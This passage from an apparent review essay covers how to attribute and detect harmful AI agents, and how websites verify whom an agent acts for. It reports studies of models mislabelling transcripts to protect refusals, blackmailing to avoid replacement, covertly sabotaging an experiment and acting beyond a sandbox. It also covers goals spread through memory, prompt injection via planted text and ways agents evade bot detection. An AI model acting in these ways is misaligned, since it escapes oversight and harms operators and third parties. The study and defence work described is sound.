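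The operator should then cut off the agent's access, replace any exposed passwords and remove the text. A counterparty who suspects hijacking should tell the operator quickly. But if the operator is malicious, the message would only warn him, and the counterparty is least able to tell whether the agent was hijacked or the operator is malicious.

### Goals from training and from memory

Training can produce a goal nobody intended, for example when the reward measures something slightly different from what the developer wanted. Such a goal should reappear across operators, prompts and tasks, even when no instruction calls for it.

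Lynch and colleagues report an experiment that comes close to this standard. They collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as helping with mass surveillance. Other models then had to label each transcript according to whether Claude had followed its operator's instructions. The correct label was always "non-compliant". The researchers changed only what the prompt stated about the label's use:

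- In the standard version, developers would use transcripts labelled non-compliant to discourage such behaviour in future models.
- In the reversed version, they would discourage the behaviour in transcripts labelled compliant.
- In the neutral version, the prompt did not state any consequence.

Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time in the standard version, 16.7% in the reversed version and 27.8% in the neutral one. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% in the standard version to 3.3% in the reversed one. The transcripts and the correct answer were the same in each version, so the stated consequence must have affected the labels. These judges tended to choose whichever label would preserve the refusals. Adding an option to decline removed most of the wrong labels, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave a wrong label in 26.7% of calls.

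This is much better evidence of a goal than a single alarming transcript. The prompt did not ask the judges to protect refusals, so the goal probably came from training, although the experiment doesn't trace it to particular training data. The experiment also doesn't show that Claude models are unusual in acting on such goals. Models from other developers mislabelled about 1% to 14% of the transcripts in the standard version, but the researchers had picked subjects that Claude models often treat as morally important.

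The developer is best placed to find a harmful goal in the model itself, since it can test the model in many settings and examine its training. An operator sees the model only in its own deployment, and a counterparty sees even less. The remedy is to retrain or withdraw the model, because banning one operator would leave the same goal in every other deployment.

An agent can also pick up a goal while it is running. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* that a misaligned agent can leave a goal in its persistent memory for a later session to carry out. The later agent had an ordinary prompt and an unrelated task. No outsider had planted anything, unlike in Ash's case, where a researcher got the agent to remember rules.

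The researchers made the first agent misaligned by changing its prompt, so they did not measure how often agents become misaligned on their own. When the prompt stated the harmful goal, the goal was passed on and led to the harmful action in 58% of runs. When the prompt described only what the agent cared about, this happened in 18% of runs. Removing the misaligned prompt eliminated the effect. Goals could also survive 100 sessions of unrelated work, so the session that caused the problem may be long past by the time anyone notices it.

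To identify an inherited goal, the operator has to find the note and trace who wrote it. If an outsider supplied the content, the agent was hijacked. If an earlier session of the agent wrote it unprompted, the operator needs to investigate that session too. Retraining the later agent would not fix the problem, because it has no such goal without the note. Deleting the note helps, but Das and colleagues found that agents without a memory tool sometimes left the goal in ordinary files, so the operator has to search those as well.

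### Overreach and plain error

An overreaching agent does something harmful because it helps with the task it was given. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, describe such an agent as choosing the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left[U(a) - \lambda\,\mathbf{1}\{R(a) > \delta\}\right].$$

Here $U$ is how well the action serves the task, $R$ is how badly it breaks a rule, $\delta$ is the most serious breach that people would tolerate, and $\lambda$ is the agent's internal penalty for exceeding $\delta$. A safe agent would never choose an action with $R$ above $\delta$, while an overreaching agent chooses one whenever the gain for the task is larger than $\lambda$.

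Most of the ten models that Wang and colleagues tested misbehaved in more than 65% of runs. These rates are a poor guide to how the models behave in ordinary use, because a program had rewritten each scenario until the conflict was sharp and half of the available actions were harmful.

Much of the research on this subject starts from *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues. It put models in fictional companies as email agents and gave them goals such as serving American interests. The models found scattered messages that revealed a threat to the goal and a harmful way to protect it. Some blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced, and others leaked documents or took actions that would have let someone die. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Chen and colleagues object that the study relied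 on a small set of handmade scenarios.

The 2025 study showed that models would do these things, but a blackmail rate alone doesn't explain why. To find out, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, separated the scenarios into goals and harms. They paired 14 goals with 18 harms to create 252 conflicts, in each of which the model could either do the harm or lose the goal. The goals ranged from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths, and the harms included threatening to reveal someone's affair.

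In the simplest version, the model chose between two labelled answers. The researchers separately asked it which goals were more important and which harms were more severe. Together, the two rankings explained 56% of the variation in its choices on held-out conflicts. The goal ranking alone explained 23% and the harm ranking alone 30%. The effect of severity is a problem for the formula above, which gives every breach beyond $\delta$ the same penalty.

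Jaipersaud and Creager then put 94 of the conflicts into fictional scenarios and changed how the model met them.

| How the model met the conflict | Harmful choices or actions |
|---|---|
| All facts in one prompt, choice between two labels | 37.5% |
| All facts in one prompt, next action described in a sentence | 47.8% |
| All facts in one prompt, next action taken by a tool call | 73.8% |
| Mailbox with the messages open and the harmful option stated | 45.3% |
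| Mailbox with the messages open and the harmful option left to infer | 25.4% |
| Mailbox in which the model had to find the messages too | 2.8% |

In the same scenario, asking for a tool call instead of a sentence raised the rate by 26 percentage points, so a chatbot-style test could make an agent look safer than it is. By contrast, the fictional setting moved choices towards refusal compared with a bare statement of the conflict.

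The 2.8% rate offers little reassurance, because the model usually failed to get as far as the dilemma. In the last mailbox, 84% of runs ended in neither the harm nor a refusal. Of the 16% that ended in one or the other, about 17.5% were harmful, which gives the overall rate (0.16 × 0.175 ≈ 0.028). A more capable agent might reach the dilemma more often, and the low overall rate doesn't show what it would do then.

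All of these results come from one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is old and small by current standards. Another language model classified the outcomes, and a researcher who checked 30 of the hardest mailbox runs agreed with its classification on 25. The prompt supplied every goal, so the study tests how far a model will go for an assigned goal and can't show what goals it would have without one.

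Plain error is different because the harm serves neither the assigned task nor a rival goal. Chen and colleagues give the example of a software update that misroutes a function, so that an agent asking for one kind of patient record receives another and discloses private data. If the agent misunderstood the facts, correcting the misunderstanding should change what it does. The operator can usually see such errors in the trajectory, fix them with better information or software, and undo the damage where possible.

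Overreach and error are easy to confuse, as Anthropic found with the break-ins during its cyber evaluations. In July 2026 it described three of them as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that its internet access was simulated. Anthropic later withdrew that explanation. In the worst break-in, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic showed the outputs from that run one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly drew that conclusion after only about 1 in 100 of its actions.

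Anthropic also re-ran parts of the incident with edited evidence. At one point, signs that the target was real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model kept acting outside its sandbox about as often as before. It stopped using the original upload route only after an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet. This behaviour is hard to explain as a simple mistake. Anthropic now describes the conduct as reckless and the reasoning as biased, but it found no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

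A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of re-runs when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when three more turns of the agent's own work followed it. A rule in the opening instructions may likewise lose its effect, so an operator dealing with overreach should narrow the agent's permissions and require approval for irreversible steps. Developers can use the same re-runs to look for overreach that persists across deployments and train against it.

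### Whether an agent has goals at all

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can explain a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and acted sensibly on them, an approach he called the intentional stance. On his view, a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way has beliefs and desires in the sense that matters, and we need not find a separate inner object that is the desire. For example, we can predict that the woman's agent will look for the price on a site it has never visited, even if we know nothing about its internal calculations.

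*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by MacDermott and colleagues, turns a similar idea into a measure. Suppose that $U$ is a candidate goal, expressed as a score for each outcome. For every average score that an agent could achieve, we take the most random way of acting that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond its performance on $U$. The measure is how much better the best of these models predicts the agent's real decisions than uniform guessing does:

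$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{d}\left(\log_2 \pi'(d) - \log_2 \frac{1}{n_d}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's way of acting, $\Pi_U$ is the set of most-random models, and $n_d$ is the number of options at decision $d$. If an agent always picks the cheapest of four phone plans, the goal "lowest bill" predicts its choices perfectly, and the agent scores $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits per decision. An agent that picks at random scores 0. One that always picks the most expensive plan also scores 2, because the measure reflects how unlikely the agent's performance on $U$ is to be an accident, and very bad performance can be as unlikely to happen by accident as very good performance.

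Suppose the cheapest plan always comes from the provider that pays the agent's operator a commission. "Highest commission" then also scores 2 bits, and we can't separate the two goals until the agent meets a case where a more expensive plan carries the commission. This is why the definition of a goal used here refers to varied situations.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* tests a goal that the observer has proposed. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises that paper's definition of goal-directedness on conceptual and technical grounds and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It argues that looking for goals inside the model has the same problem, because researchers still have to decide what would count as a goal. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of several interacting agents. The phone example supports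 part of the criticism, since we chose both the candidate goals and the list of options. But the provider only needs to know whether "steal this number" predicts the agent's next step better than "switch this customer's plan", which doesn't require an observer-independent fact about agency. Two observers who agree on those candidates can compare the same evidence.

Another objection is that models play roles. Human writing contains many schemers, including fictional computers that resist being switched off, and a prompt can lead a model trained on that writing to act like one. Lynch and colleagues describe a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled an experiment it had been told to carry out. The simulated workspace contained old messages in which "Gemini" had already objected to the experiment, so the scenario had supplied much of the character. In 12 of 20 runs, the model also wrote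 that it might be in an evaluation. It covertly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but there were too few runs to tell whether the suspicion affected its behaviour.

A model playing a role can still do damage. A blackmail email has the same effect on its recipient if the model wrote it in character, and the GTG-1002 operators gave the model a role to get it to carry out real break-ins. The objection that the model is only playing a role is more useful as a claim about where the conduct comes from. Retraining may be unnecessary if the conduct stops when the operator changes the prompt or removes the old messages. But if it persists through many such changes, calling it a role does not make it less of a goal in the sense used here.

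*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) examines the quality of the evidence for AI scheming, meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. It compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and researchers were excited when she signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs of repeated begging for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

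Summerfield and colleagues argue that work on scheming also relies on striking anecdotes and lacks control conditions. They also point out that "scheming" combines several claims: that a system has misaligned goals, pursues them without instruction, knows people would object and hides them, and knows it is an AI system that people can train. A test may support only one of these claims. In one well-known experiment, researchers told the model to achieve its goal at all costs, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a model does without such an instruction.

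The criticism fits much of the early work, and some of it still applies. Lynch and colleagues state that they chose their 2026 case studies because they were striking. But their labelling experiment included the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues asked for, and the labels changed when the consequence was reversed. Das and colleagues also compared their misaligned agents with agents that lacked the misaligned prompt. Such controls can show that an outcome guides a model's behaviour, but not whether the model intends that outcome. Showing that the outcome guides behaviour is usually enough for recognising harmful agents. Summerfield and colleagues want better tests because they take the risk seriously.

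### One deleted log file

Suppose a company's agent is fixing a slow server and deletes a log file that records the server's users. The deletion could have come from any of the six sources.

| Source | Why the agent deleted the file | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious operator | The employee running the agent wanted to hide his own access | His instructions, and similar deletions on other servers he used |
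| Hijacked agent | A web page about slow servers contained an instruction to delete the log | The page's text in the trajectory just before the deletion |
| Goal from training | The model tends to remove records of its own actions | The same model deletes such records for unrelated operators, with no instruction and no benefit to the task |
| Goal from memory | A note from an earlier session told it to remove the log when it could | The note, and the session that wrote it |
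| Overreach | The disk was full, and deleting the log was the quickest way to free space | The agent recognised that the log was needed, and leaves it alone when there is space elsewhere |
| Plain error | It mistook the log for a temporary file | The agent misread the file's name, and keeps the file once somebody corrects it |

The colleague can't tell from the missing file which of these explanations is right. The company can start by reading the trajectory, then give copies of the agent the same job with one condition changed, such as a larger disk or an empty memory. It would need the developer's help to compare deployments at other companies. None of this works well if the agent could also delete its own trajectory, so the harness should store it where the agent can't write.

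## Telling agents from people and from ordinary scripts

A company can read its own agent's trajectory, but the operator of a website sees only the agent's requests for that site's pages and, if the agent runs a browser, some clicks and keystrokes. From these, the operator can often tell whether a visitor is a person, an agent, or an ordinary script that repeats fixed steps.

Websites have commercial and security reasons to identify automated visitors. Automated visits cost money to serve, bring in no advertising revenue and distort the count of readers. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) also mentions schemes that charge AI visitors for each page, which work only if the site can identify whom to charge. Attackers also use automation to test stolen passwords and buy up tickets.

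For years a site could admit a few well-known crawlers, such as Google's, and block everything else that looked automated. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* that this no longer works well when the automated visitor may be booking a train ticket for a customer. Cequence, which sells bot protection, examined 281,627 agent visits to sites in five industries in mid-October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, in 85% of the visits the agent only read pages or compared products. In about one in seven it went on to book, buy, sign in or manage an account. A site that blocked all agents would lose sales, so it can't decide whether to admit a visitor just by knowing that it is an agent.

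### Declared, undeclared and disguised agents

In Help Net Security's *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human*, Zohaib Ahmed, the chief executive of Resemble AI, sorts agents by how they present themselves. A declared agent identifies itself in the user-agent string (a short text in each request that names the visitor's software) or in a signed header. An undeclared agent doesn't identify itself or try to hide, so it leaves the usual traces of browser automation. A disguised agent changes its identity or its browser's characteristics to look like a regular visitor.

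A site often cannot tell an undeclared agent from a disguised one. Many agents drive an ordinary copy of Chrome, so a user-agent string that names Chrome is true and does not show whether the operator wanted to hide. Ahmed's scheme also has no category for ordinary scripts that claim to be agents, which are common visitors.

Many sites still rely on CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Fayolle and colleagues built test sites with a CAPTCHA and several other common defences, and sent six agents to them. OpenClaw got past every defence, as did Anthropic's Claude for Chrome when using one of the two models they tried. The site must then rely on signals that visitors give off without being asked.

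### The stated name

Reading the user-agent string takes almost no effort, but it only identifies visitors that name themselves honestly, because a visitor can put any text there.

In one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer agent. Help Net Security reports that every visit targeted the sign-in page and returned an error. The visits were a credential-stuffing attack, in which attackers try stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. They numbered about one and a half times the genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week.

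These figures come from Cequence, which has a product to sell. Other vendors also report impersonation but disagree about how common it is. IT Brief reports that DataDome counted 16.4 million requests that falsely used the name of Meta's agent Meta-externalagent and 7.9 million that falsely used ChatGPT-User. The highest rate of impersonation DataDome found for any agent was nearly 2.4%, for PerplexityBot, so most requests under these names were apparently genuine. HUMAN Security's *CISOs Guide AI and Agentic Traffic* describes the false share as significant for bots claiming to come from ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity. Academic studies from 2026 can't show how common impersonation is, because they are mostly controlled experiments in which the researchers ran the agents themselves.

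Blocking by name also penalises agents that identify themselves honestly. Wang and colleagues switched on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots and sent seven agents to their site. The controls fully blocked only Manus, which Cloudflare lists as a verified bot, so it was probably blocked because it identified itself. The other six finished their tasks. Cryptographic signatures make a name much harder to fake, but an agent can decline to sign.

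### Network origin

An IP address shows which network a request came from. An address in a data centre suggests automation, since few people browse from there. This helps identify agents that run in the cloud, but an agent on the user's laptop shares her address and its good reputation. Some cloud services also route their agents through home internet connections. Fayolle and colleagues saw visits from Browser Use's cloud agents arrive through 35 different networks.

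The site can also examine the first message of an encrypted connection, in which the visitor's software lists the encryption methods it supports. The list differs between programs, but when an agent controls the user's own Chrome, Chrome sends much the same list as when the user is browsing.

Fayolle and colleagues trained a classifier to name the source of a visit: a person, a particular automation tool or a particular agent.

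| Evidence | Visits classified correctly |
|---|---|
| IP address and network | 60% |
| Encryption message | 45% |
| Both of these | 81% |
| Browser fingerprint | 93% |
| All of these | 99% |

Network evidence is becoming less useful. Ahmed expects location and IP address to stop being useful within six months. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the home connections are also evidence of a decline. Relying on an address's reputation can also let obvious scripts in. One of Cloudflare's free defences admitted simple download tools that identified themselves by name, apparently because the researchers ran them from university addresses.

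### The browser fingerprint

A program in the page can read the screen size, fonts, number of processor cores and many other details from the visitor's browser. Together, these details make up a browser fingerprint. Fayolle et al. and Wang et al. both found that ChatGPT Agent reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores, an unusual combination that makes it easy to spot.

Fingerprints describe the machine more than the agent. On the same Mac, OpenAI's Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome produced identical ones, so Wang and colleagues' classifier confused them. It reached an $F_1$ of 0.82 from fingerprints alone, where

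$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Here $P$ is the share of correct labels among visits given a particular label, and $R$ is the share of visits given that label among all those that should have it.

The comparison with people is also weaker than the scores suggest, because Fayolle and colleagues' human visits came from two of their own machines. A classifier can score well on such data by learning to recognise those machines, which would not help it recognise members of the public.

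Some agents send requests directly, without a browser. Cequence (2026) argues that fingerprinting is useless against them because they never execute the page's code, while Fayolle and colleagues call such visitors trivial to detect. Both can be right, because a visitor that executes nothing stands out on a page made for browsers but not on an interface made for other programs, where no visitor executes page code.

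Fingerprints go out of date whenever the software changes, and several of the tools that Fayolle and colleagues studied changed within four months. In another Cequence case, a version change revealed an agent. The day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent in September 2026, new automated traffic appeared on the sites of a large phone carrier. It grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000 within three weeks. The visitors identified themselves as an ordinary desktop browser while they signed in, completed multi-factor authentication, reviewed bills and put devices in carts.

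When a new version of the browser came out, the carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt it, but the share of this traffic using it rose from almost none to around 98% in about 48 hours. People update their browsers at different times, whereas an operator can update a whole fleet of cloud browsers at once. Cequence classed more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the carrier let them continue under monitoring.

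The inference is convincing, but the version change identifies a large group of visitors rather than any single visit, and it would miss agents that run on users' own machines and update when their owners do. The link to the new personal agent seems to rest on timing, and outsiders can't check it without knowing which companies were involved.

### Typing, timing and pointer movement

Recording how a visitor types and moves the pointer takes more work, and the site has to wait for the visitor to act. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, seven agents and 56 students booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum. The students typed with long, irregular gaps and often pressed one key before releasing the previous one. Manus left about 1.4 milliseconds between keys, and Claude filled in whole fields at once unless prompted to type. Every agent's pointer jumped to each target at the moment of the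 click instead of moving across the page. A classifier given only this behavioural data achieved an $F_1$ above 0.999.

In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) also used behaviour to separate agents perfectly from people, in a test with six agents and 30 people. But their Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents moved the pointer between clicks, so only some products make the pointer jump, and those that do may stop.

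In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four detectors to label every visitor as human or bot. When Claude drove the browser, three of the detectors labelled between 30% and 39% of sessions as human. When the researchers added "agent" as a third label and trained the detectors on examples of it, they detected every agent session.

Claude acted through Playwright, a tool that lets software control a browser, and a click sent through Playwright lacks the small mouse movements a person makes. The detectors responded to that absence, not to anything about Claude's reasoning. An ordinary script that uses Playwright should lack those movements too, but the study can't show how well its detectors would separate such a script from an agent, because it used simulated bots. Some of the difference between Claude and the human participants may also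 come from their tasks, since the people were solving CAPTCHAs while Claude was filling in forms and reading pages.

A site may also have to decide what a visitor is before it has seen enough behaviour to judge. After three requests, Kang and colleagues' classifier had an $F_1$ of just over 0.6. Wang and colleagues' classifier took about a minute to approach its best performance when it used both behaviour and browser fingerprints, and about three minutes when it used behaviour alone.

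### Agents and tasks outside the training data

Near-perfect scores come from tests on the same agents and tasks that the classifier trained on. When Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, the $F_1$ using behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task. Adding browser fingerprints raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97.

New agents are a harder test, and Wang and colleagues did not design their classifier to identify them. Kang and colleagues did not try leaving an agent or a version out of the training data. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Known By Their Actions*, although they wanted to tell models apart, not to tell agents from people. They had 14 models answer questions using Wikipedia and shop on Amazon through the same harness. They then removed one model at a time from the training data and tested whether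 the classifier could tell if each session came from a model in its training data.

They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random session from the missing model gets a higher "unknown" score than a random session from a familiar one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{unknown}} > s_{\text{known}}).$$

Random guessing would score 0.5. Most models scored above 0.60, and GPT-5.4 scored highest at 0.84. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks, which means the classifier tended to rate it as more familiar than the models it was trained on. When the training data included Seed-2.0-Lite, it was the easiest model to recognise, with an $F_1$ of up to 0.96.

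Changing the harness reduced performance even more. A classifier trained on agents in one harness did little better than chance on the same models in another, but training on both harnesses brought the $F_1$ back to between 0.74 and 0.81. A detector therefore needs regular retraining as new models and harnesses appear. The experiment could not measure how often an unfamiliar agent would pass as a person, because every session came from an agent. Wang and colleagues suggest that some differences between agents and people may carry over to new agents, but they did not test this.

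Lugoloobi and colleagues see their result mainly as a danger to users, because a hostile site that recognises the model behind a visit can use an attack known to work on that model.

### The sequence of pages

Following a whole visit takes longer than reading a name, but it can expose abuse that the other signals miss. The marketplace attack was obvious from its path, since no customer visits only the sign-in page and fails every time. Cequence also claims to have blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts at a consumer brand in 31 days, about 82% of which looked too normal to trigger conventional bot detection. Cequence calls these "AI-agent requests", while Help Net Security calls them login attempts, so it is unclear how many involved a language model.

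The path can also show how an agent reads a page. Kang and colleagues included a button that appeared only when the pointer was over one panel. Of the six agents, only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked it, probably because they read the page's underlying structure, while the other four work mainly from screenshots.

However, an agent on an ordinary errand visits much the same pages as a customer would. The visitors to the phone carrier's site checked bills and looked at devices, and those page visits don't identify them as software. Page sequences should still remain useful for detecting abuse for longer than fingerprints, because a password attack has to reach the sign-in page whatever software carries it out.

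### Planted text and honeypots

The other signals detect automation. To detect a language model, a site can plant an instruction that a script would ignore and a model might follow.

Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, looked for AI agents among attackers by setting up a honeypot, a deliberately vulnerable server meant to attract attacks. They planted instructions on the server, which accepted remote logins, and analysed response times because a person could also follow the instructions but would usually take longer. In about three months the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight potential AI agents, or roughly one in a million. A test that wrongly flagged one attempt in 10,000 would have produced about 813 false alarms. The count is also old, so it is weak evidence of how many agents attack servers now.

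*Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes two later systems, AgentSnare and BlackSea. AgentSnare adds fake files and services during an attack, based on what the agent has done so far, to keep it busy in the decoy. BlackSea plants files that run code on the attacker's machine and collect information from it. If an outsider has hijacked the attacking agent, that machine could belong to an innocent operator. Attack agents can also learn to avoid decoys, and one project lets them skip any server they suspect is a honeypot.

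Planted text detects agents that follow a stranger's instructions, but the same weakness lets outsiders hijack them. It will probably detect fewer agents as developers reduce this weakness, and OpenAI already reports progress against hijacking. The agents it still detects will tend to be poorly protected ones, whether or not their goals are harmful.

Logging in to a honeypot is itself evidence of bad intent, because nobody has a legitimate reason to be there. But when an agent follows text planted on a phone provider's website, this shows only that a language model is reading the page.

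### The same class with different purposes

Even if the phone provider combined all these signals and never made a mistake, it would label both the woman's agent and the thief's agent "agent", with the same product name if they used the same product. If the thief filled in the form himself, the provider would label him "person" and might scrutinise him less than her agent. Cequence's cases have the same mismatch between label and harm, with a harmful script using a trusted agent's name and an apparently harmless agent using a browser's. The provider would know what kind of visitor it had, but not whether the woman had asked for her number to be moved.

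## Establishing whom an agent acts for

To find out whether the woman wants to move her number, the phone provider needs evidence about the people behind the agent. It might ask which software sent the form, who operates that software, what the woman has allowed it to do, and who will pay if something goes wrong. Answering one of these questions rarely answers the others. Suppose she is using a price-comparison company's switching agent.

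| Question | Answer in her case | What could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Which software is this? | The company's switching agent | A signed request or an agent identifier |
| Who operates it? | The comparison company | A signing key on the company's own web domain, or a credential that names a legal entity |
| What may it do? | Move her number to a plan under $25 a month | A permission that she has signed and that expires |
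| Who answers for harm? | Perhaps the company, perhaps the woman, perhaps the model's developer | A link to a legal person, and a contract or court that assigns liability |

Knowing which language model an agent uses often does little to establish whom it acts for. Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* reports that Spain's data protection agency has received its first notification of a breach that an AI agent allegedly carried out. The agent got into an application, changed personal data and opened invoices. According to the agency, it used a known language model, but that description fits a huge number of operators. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 prominent agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that nearly all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Biometric Update describes the Spanish agent as having gone rogue, but an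 agent following a thief's instructions could have done the same.

### A signed web request

A digital signature lets a website check the name a visitor gives. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) describes a general method for signing parts of a web request. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published it as the proposed standard RFC 9421. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft from the IETF's Web Bot Auth project, adapts the method to bots and agents.

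If the comparison company adopted it, a visit to the phone provider would go like this:

1. The company generates a key pair, which is two mathematically linked numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed address on its own website.
2. Before the agent requests the sign-up page, its software lists the parts of the request that it will sign. These have to include the provider's site and the address of the company's key directory. The software adds the time, an expiry time, a short code computed from the public key, and a tag that marks this as a bot's signature.
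3. The software joins these items into one text $m$ and computes a signature $\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{private}}, m)$. It sends the request with the signature, the list of signed parts and the directory's address.
4. The provider's site fetches the directory, finds the public key that matches the code, rebuilds $m$ from the request it received, and accepts the signature only if $\mathrm{Verify}(k_{\text{public}}, m, \sigma)$ is true.

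If someone alters a signed part of the request in transit, the site rebuilds a different $m$ and the check fails. An impostor can name the company's directory but can't produce a matching signature without the private key. The password attack on the marketplace, which used a consumer agent's name, would have failed this check if the genuine agent had signed its requests and the marketplace had required signatures.

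The site has to record which directory each key came from. Otherwise, an attacker could publish a key in his own directory, wait for the site to store it, and then sign a request with that key while naming the company's directory. If the site looked up stored keys by code alone, it would find a match and attribute the request to the company. The company could not detect this, because the site would never contact the company's directory.

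The signature also may cover only the destination site. If so, anyone who observes a signed request can attach the same signature to a different request to that site until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. An agent can choose to sign the particular page as well. To cover what the agent typed into a form, which is the most important part of a request to move a phone number, its software must also add a digest (a short code computed from the content) and sign that.

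A stolen private key is harder to deal with because the draft has no way to revoke one. The company can remove the key from its directory, but each site keeps accepting it until the site's stored copy of the directory expires.

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature shows that somebody who holds a key from that directory signed the message, but not who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. If the directory is on a company's own domain, whoever controls the domain vouches for the keys, so the provider can rely on what it already knows about the company. But a thief can also register a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly, then drop the domain once it has a bad reputation. The protocol is for honest operators who want sites to recognise them, and it does not try to prevent this kind of abuse.

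### A permission that expires

The provider still doesn't know whether the woman asked for anything. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for her to show that she did. It builds on OAuth 2.0, which lets someone allow a calendar service to read her flight bookings without giving it her airline password, and on OpenID Connect, which adds information about who the person is.

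In their design the woman logs in to an identity provider, which issues a user token describing her. She registers the agent there, and it gets a token of its own with an identifier and perhaps a description of its abilities. Then she signs a delegation token:

$$D = \mathrm{Sign}\big(k_{\text{woman}},\ [\,h(T_{\text{user}}),\ h(T_{\text{agent}}),\ \text{scope},\ \text{expiry}\,]\big)$$

Here $h$ turns each of the other two tokens into a short code, so nobody can attach her permission to a different person or agent. The scope lists what the agent may do. The agent presents all three tokens to the phone company, which checks the signatures, confirms that the permission has not expired or been withdrawn, and compares the request with the scope.

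This is much better evidence than anything the provider could get from the agent's typing or browser. The thief's agent would arrive with a delegation from the thief or with none, and the company that holds the woman's number could see that the account holder had not signed. To get past the check, the thief would need to sign as her, and how hard that is depends on the identity provider. South and colleagues allow the user's identity to rest on as little as an email account, so a thief who had taken over her mailbox might be able to delegate in her name.

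Defining the scope of an agent's authority is the difficult part. South and colleagues distinguish limits on which tasks an agent may do, such as switching a phone plan, from limits on which resources it may use, such as particular accounts and files. People find it easiest to state limits in ordinary language, but a phrase like "private emails" is too vague for software to enforce. South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate the user's wishes into precise rules, which the user then reviews. They prefer rules about resources because ordinary software can enforce them even if someone tricks the model. The paper describes a design and leaves open how reliably models would do the translation.

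Suppose a comparison site contains hidden text telling the woman's agent to move her number to a phone the attacker controls. A token with the scope "may transfer this number" would permit the theft, while one that names the new provider and the new account would block it. But she can't name the new provider at the start, because she is using the agent to choose one. She could sign a broad permission and accept the risk, or sign a narrow one after the agent has chosen. The second option is safer, but it adds to the requests that cause consent fatigue.

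A delegation can also show the other party what an agent can't do. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that can read only text but logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary password. When the portal provides a video assessment, the agent ignores it, and the doctor relies on the agent's incomplete diagnosis. If the delegation token had listed the agent's limits, the portal could have requested that a person review the video.

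### Identifiers for single agents

The comparison company may run ten thousand copies of its agent with one signing key. If an outsider hijacks one copy through its memory, the provider would want to refuse that copy and keep serving the rest. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues propose identifiers for individual instances for reasons like this. A system card, which a developer publishes to describe a model, covers the product and doesn't distinguish between running copies. An instance's identifier could include a record of earlier incidents, which Chan and colleagues expect to become more useful as agents run longer and with less supervision.

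*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), also by Chan and colleagues, distinguishes an agent's identifier from two things it might contain. Identity binding links an agent or its actions to a legal person. Certification would give some assurance about how the agent instance behaves. This is closer to what the phone provider wants, but it is only as reliable as the testing behind it, and an agent with a memory can change after the test.

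An operator can also delete a copy with a bad record and start another. A permanent identifier would therefore have to be tied to something the operator can't replace as easily.

### Standards and adoption

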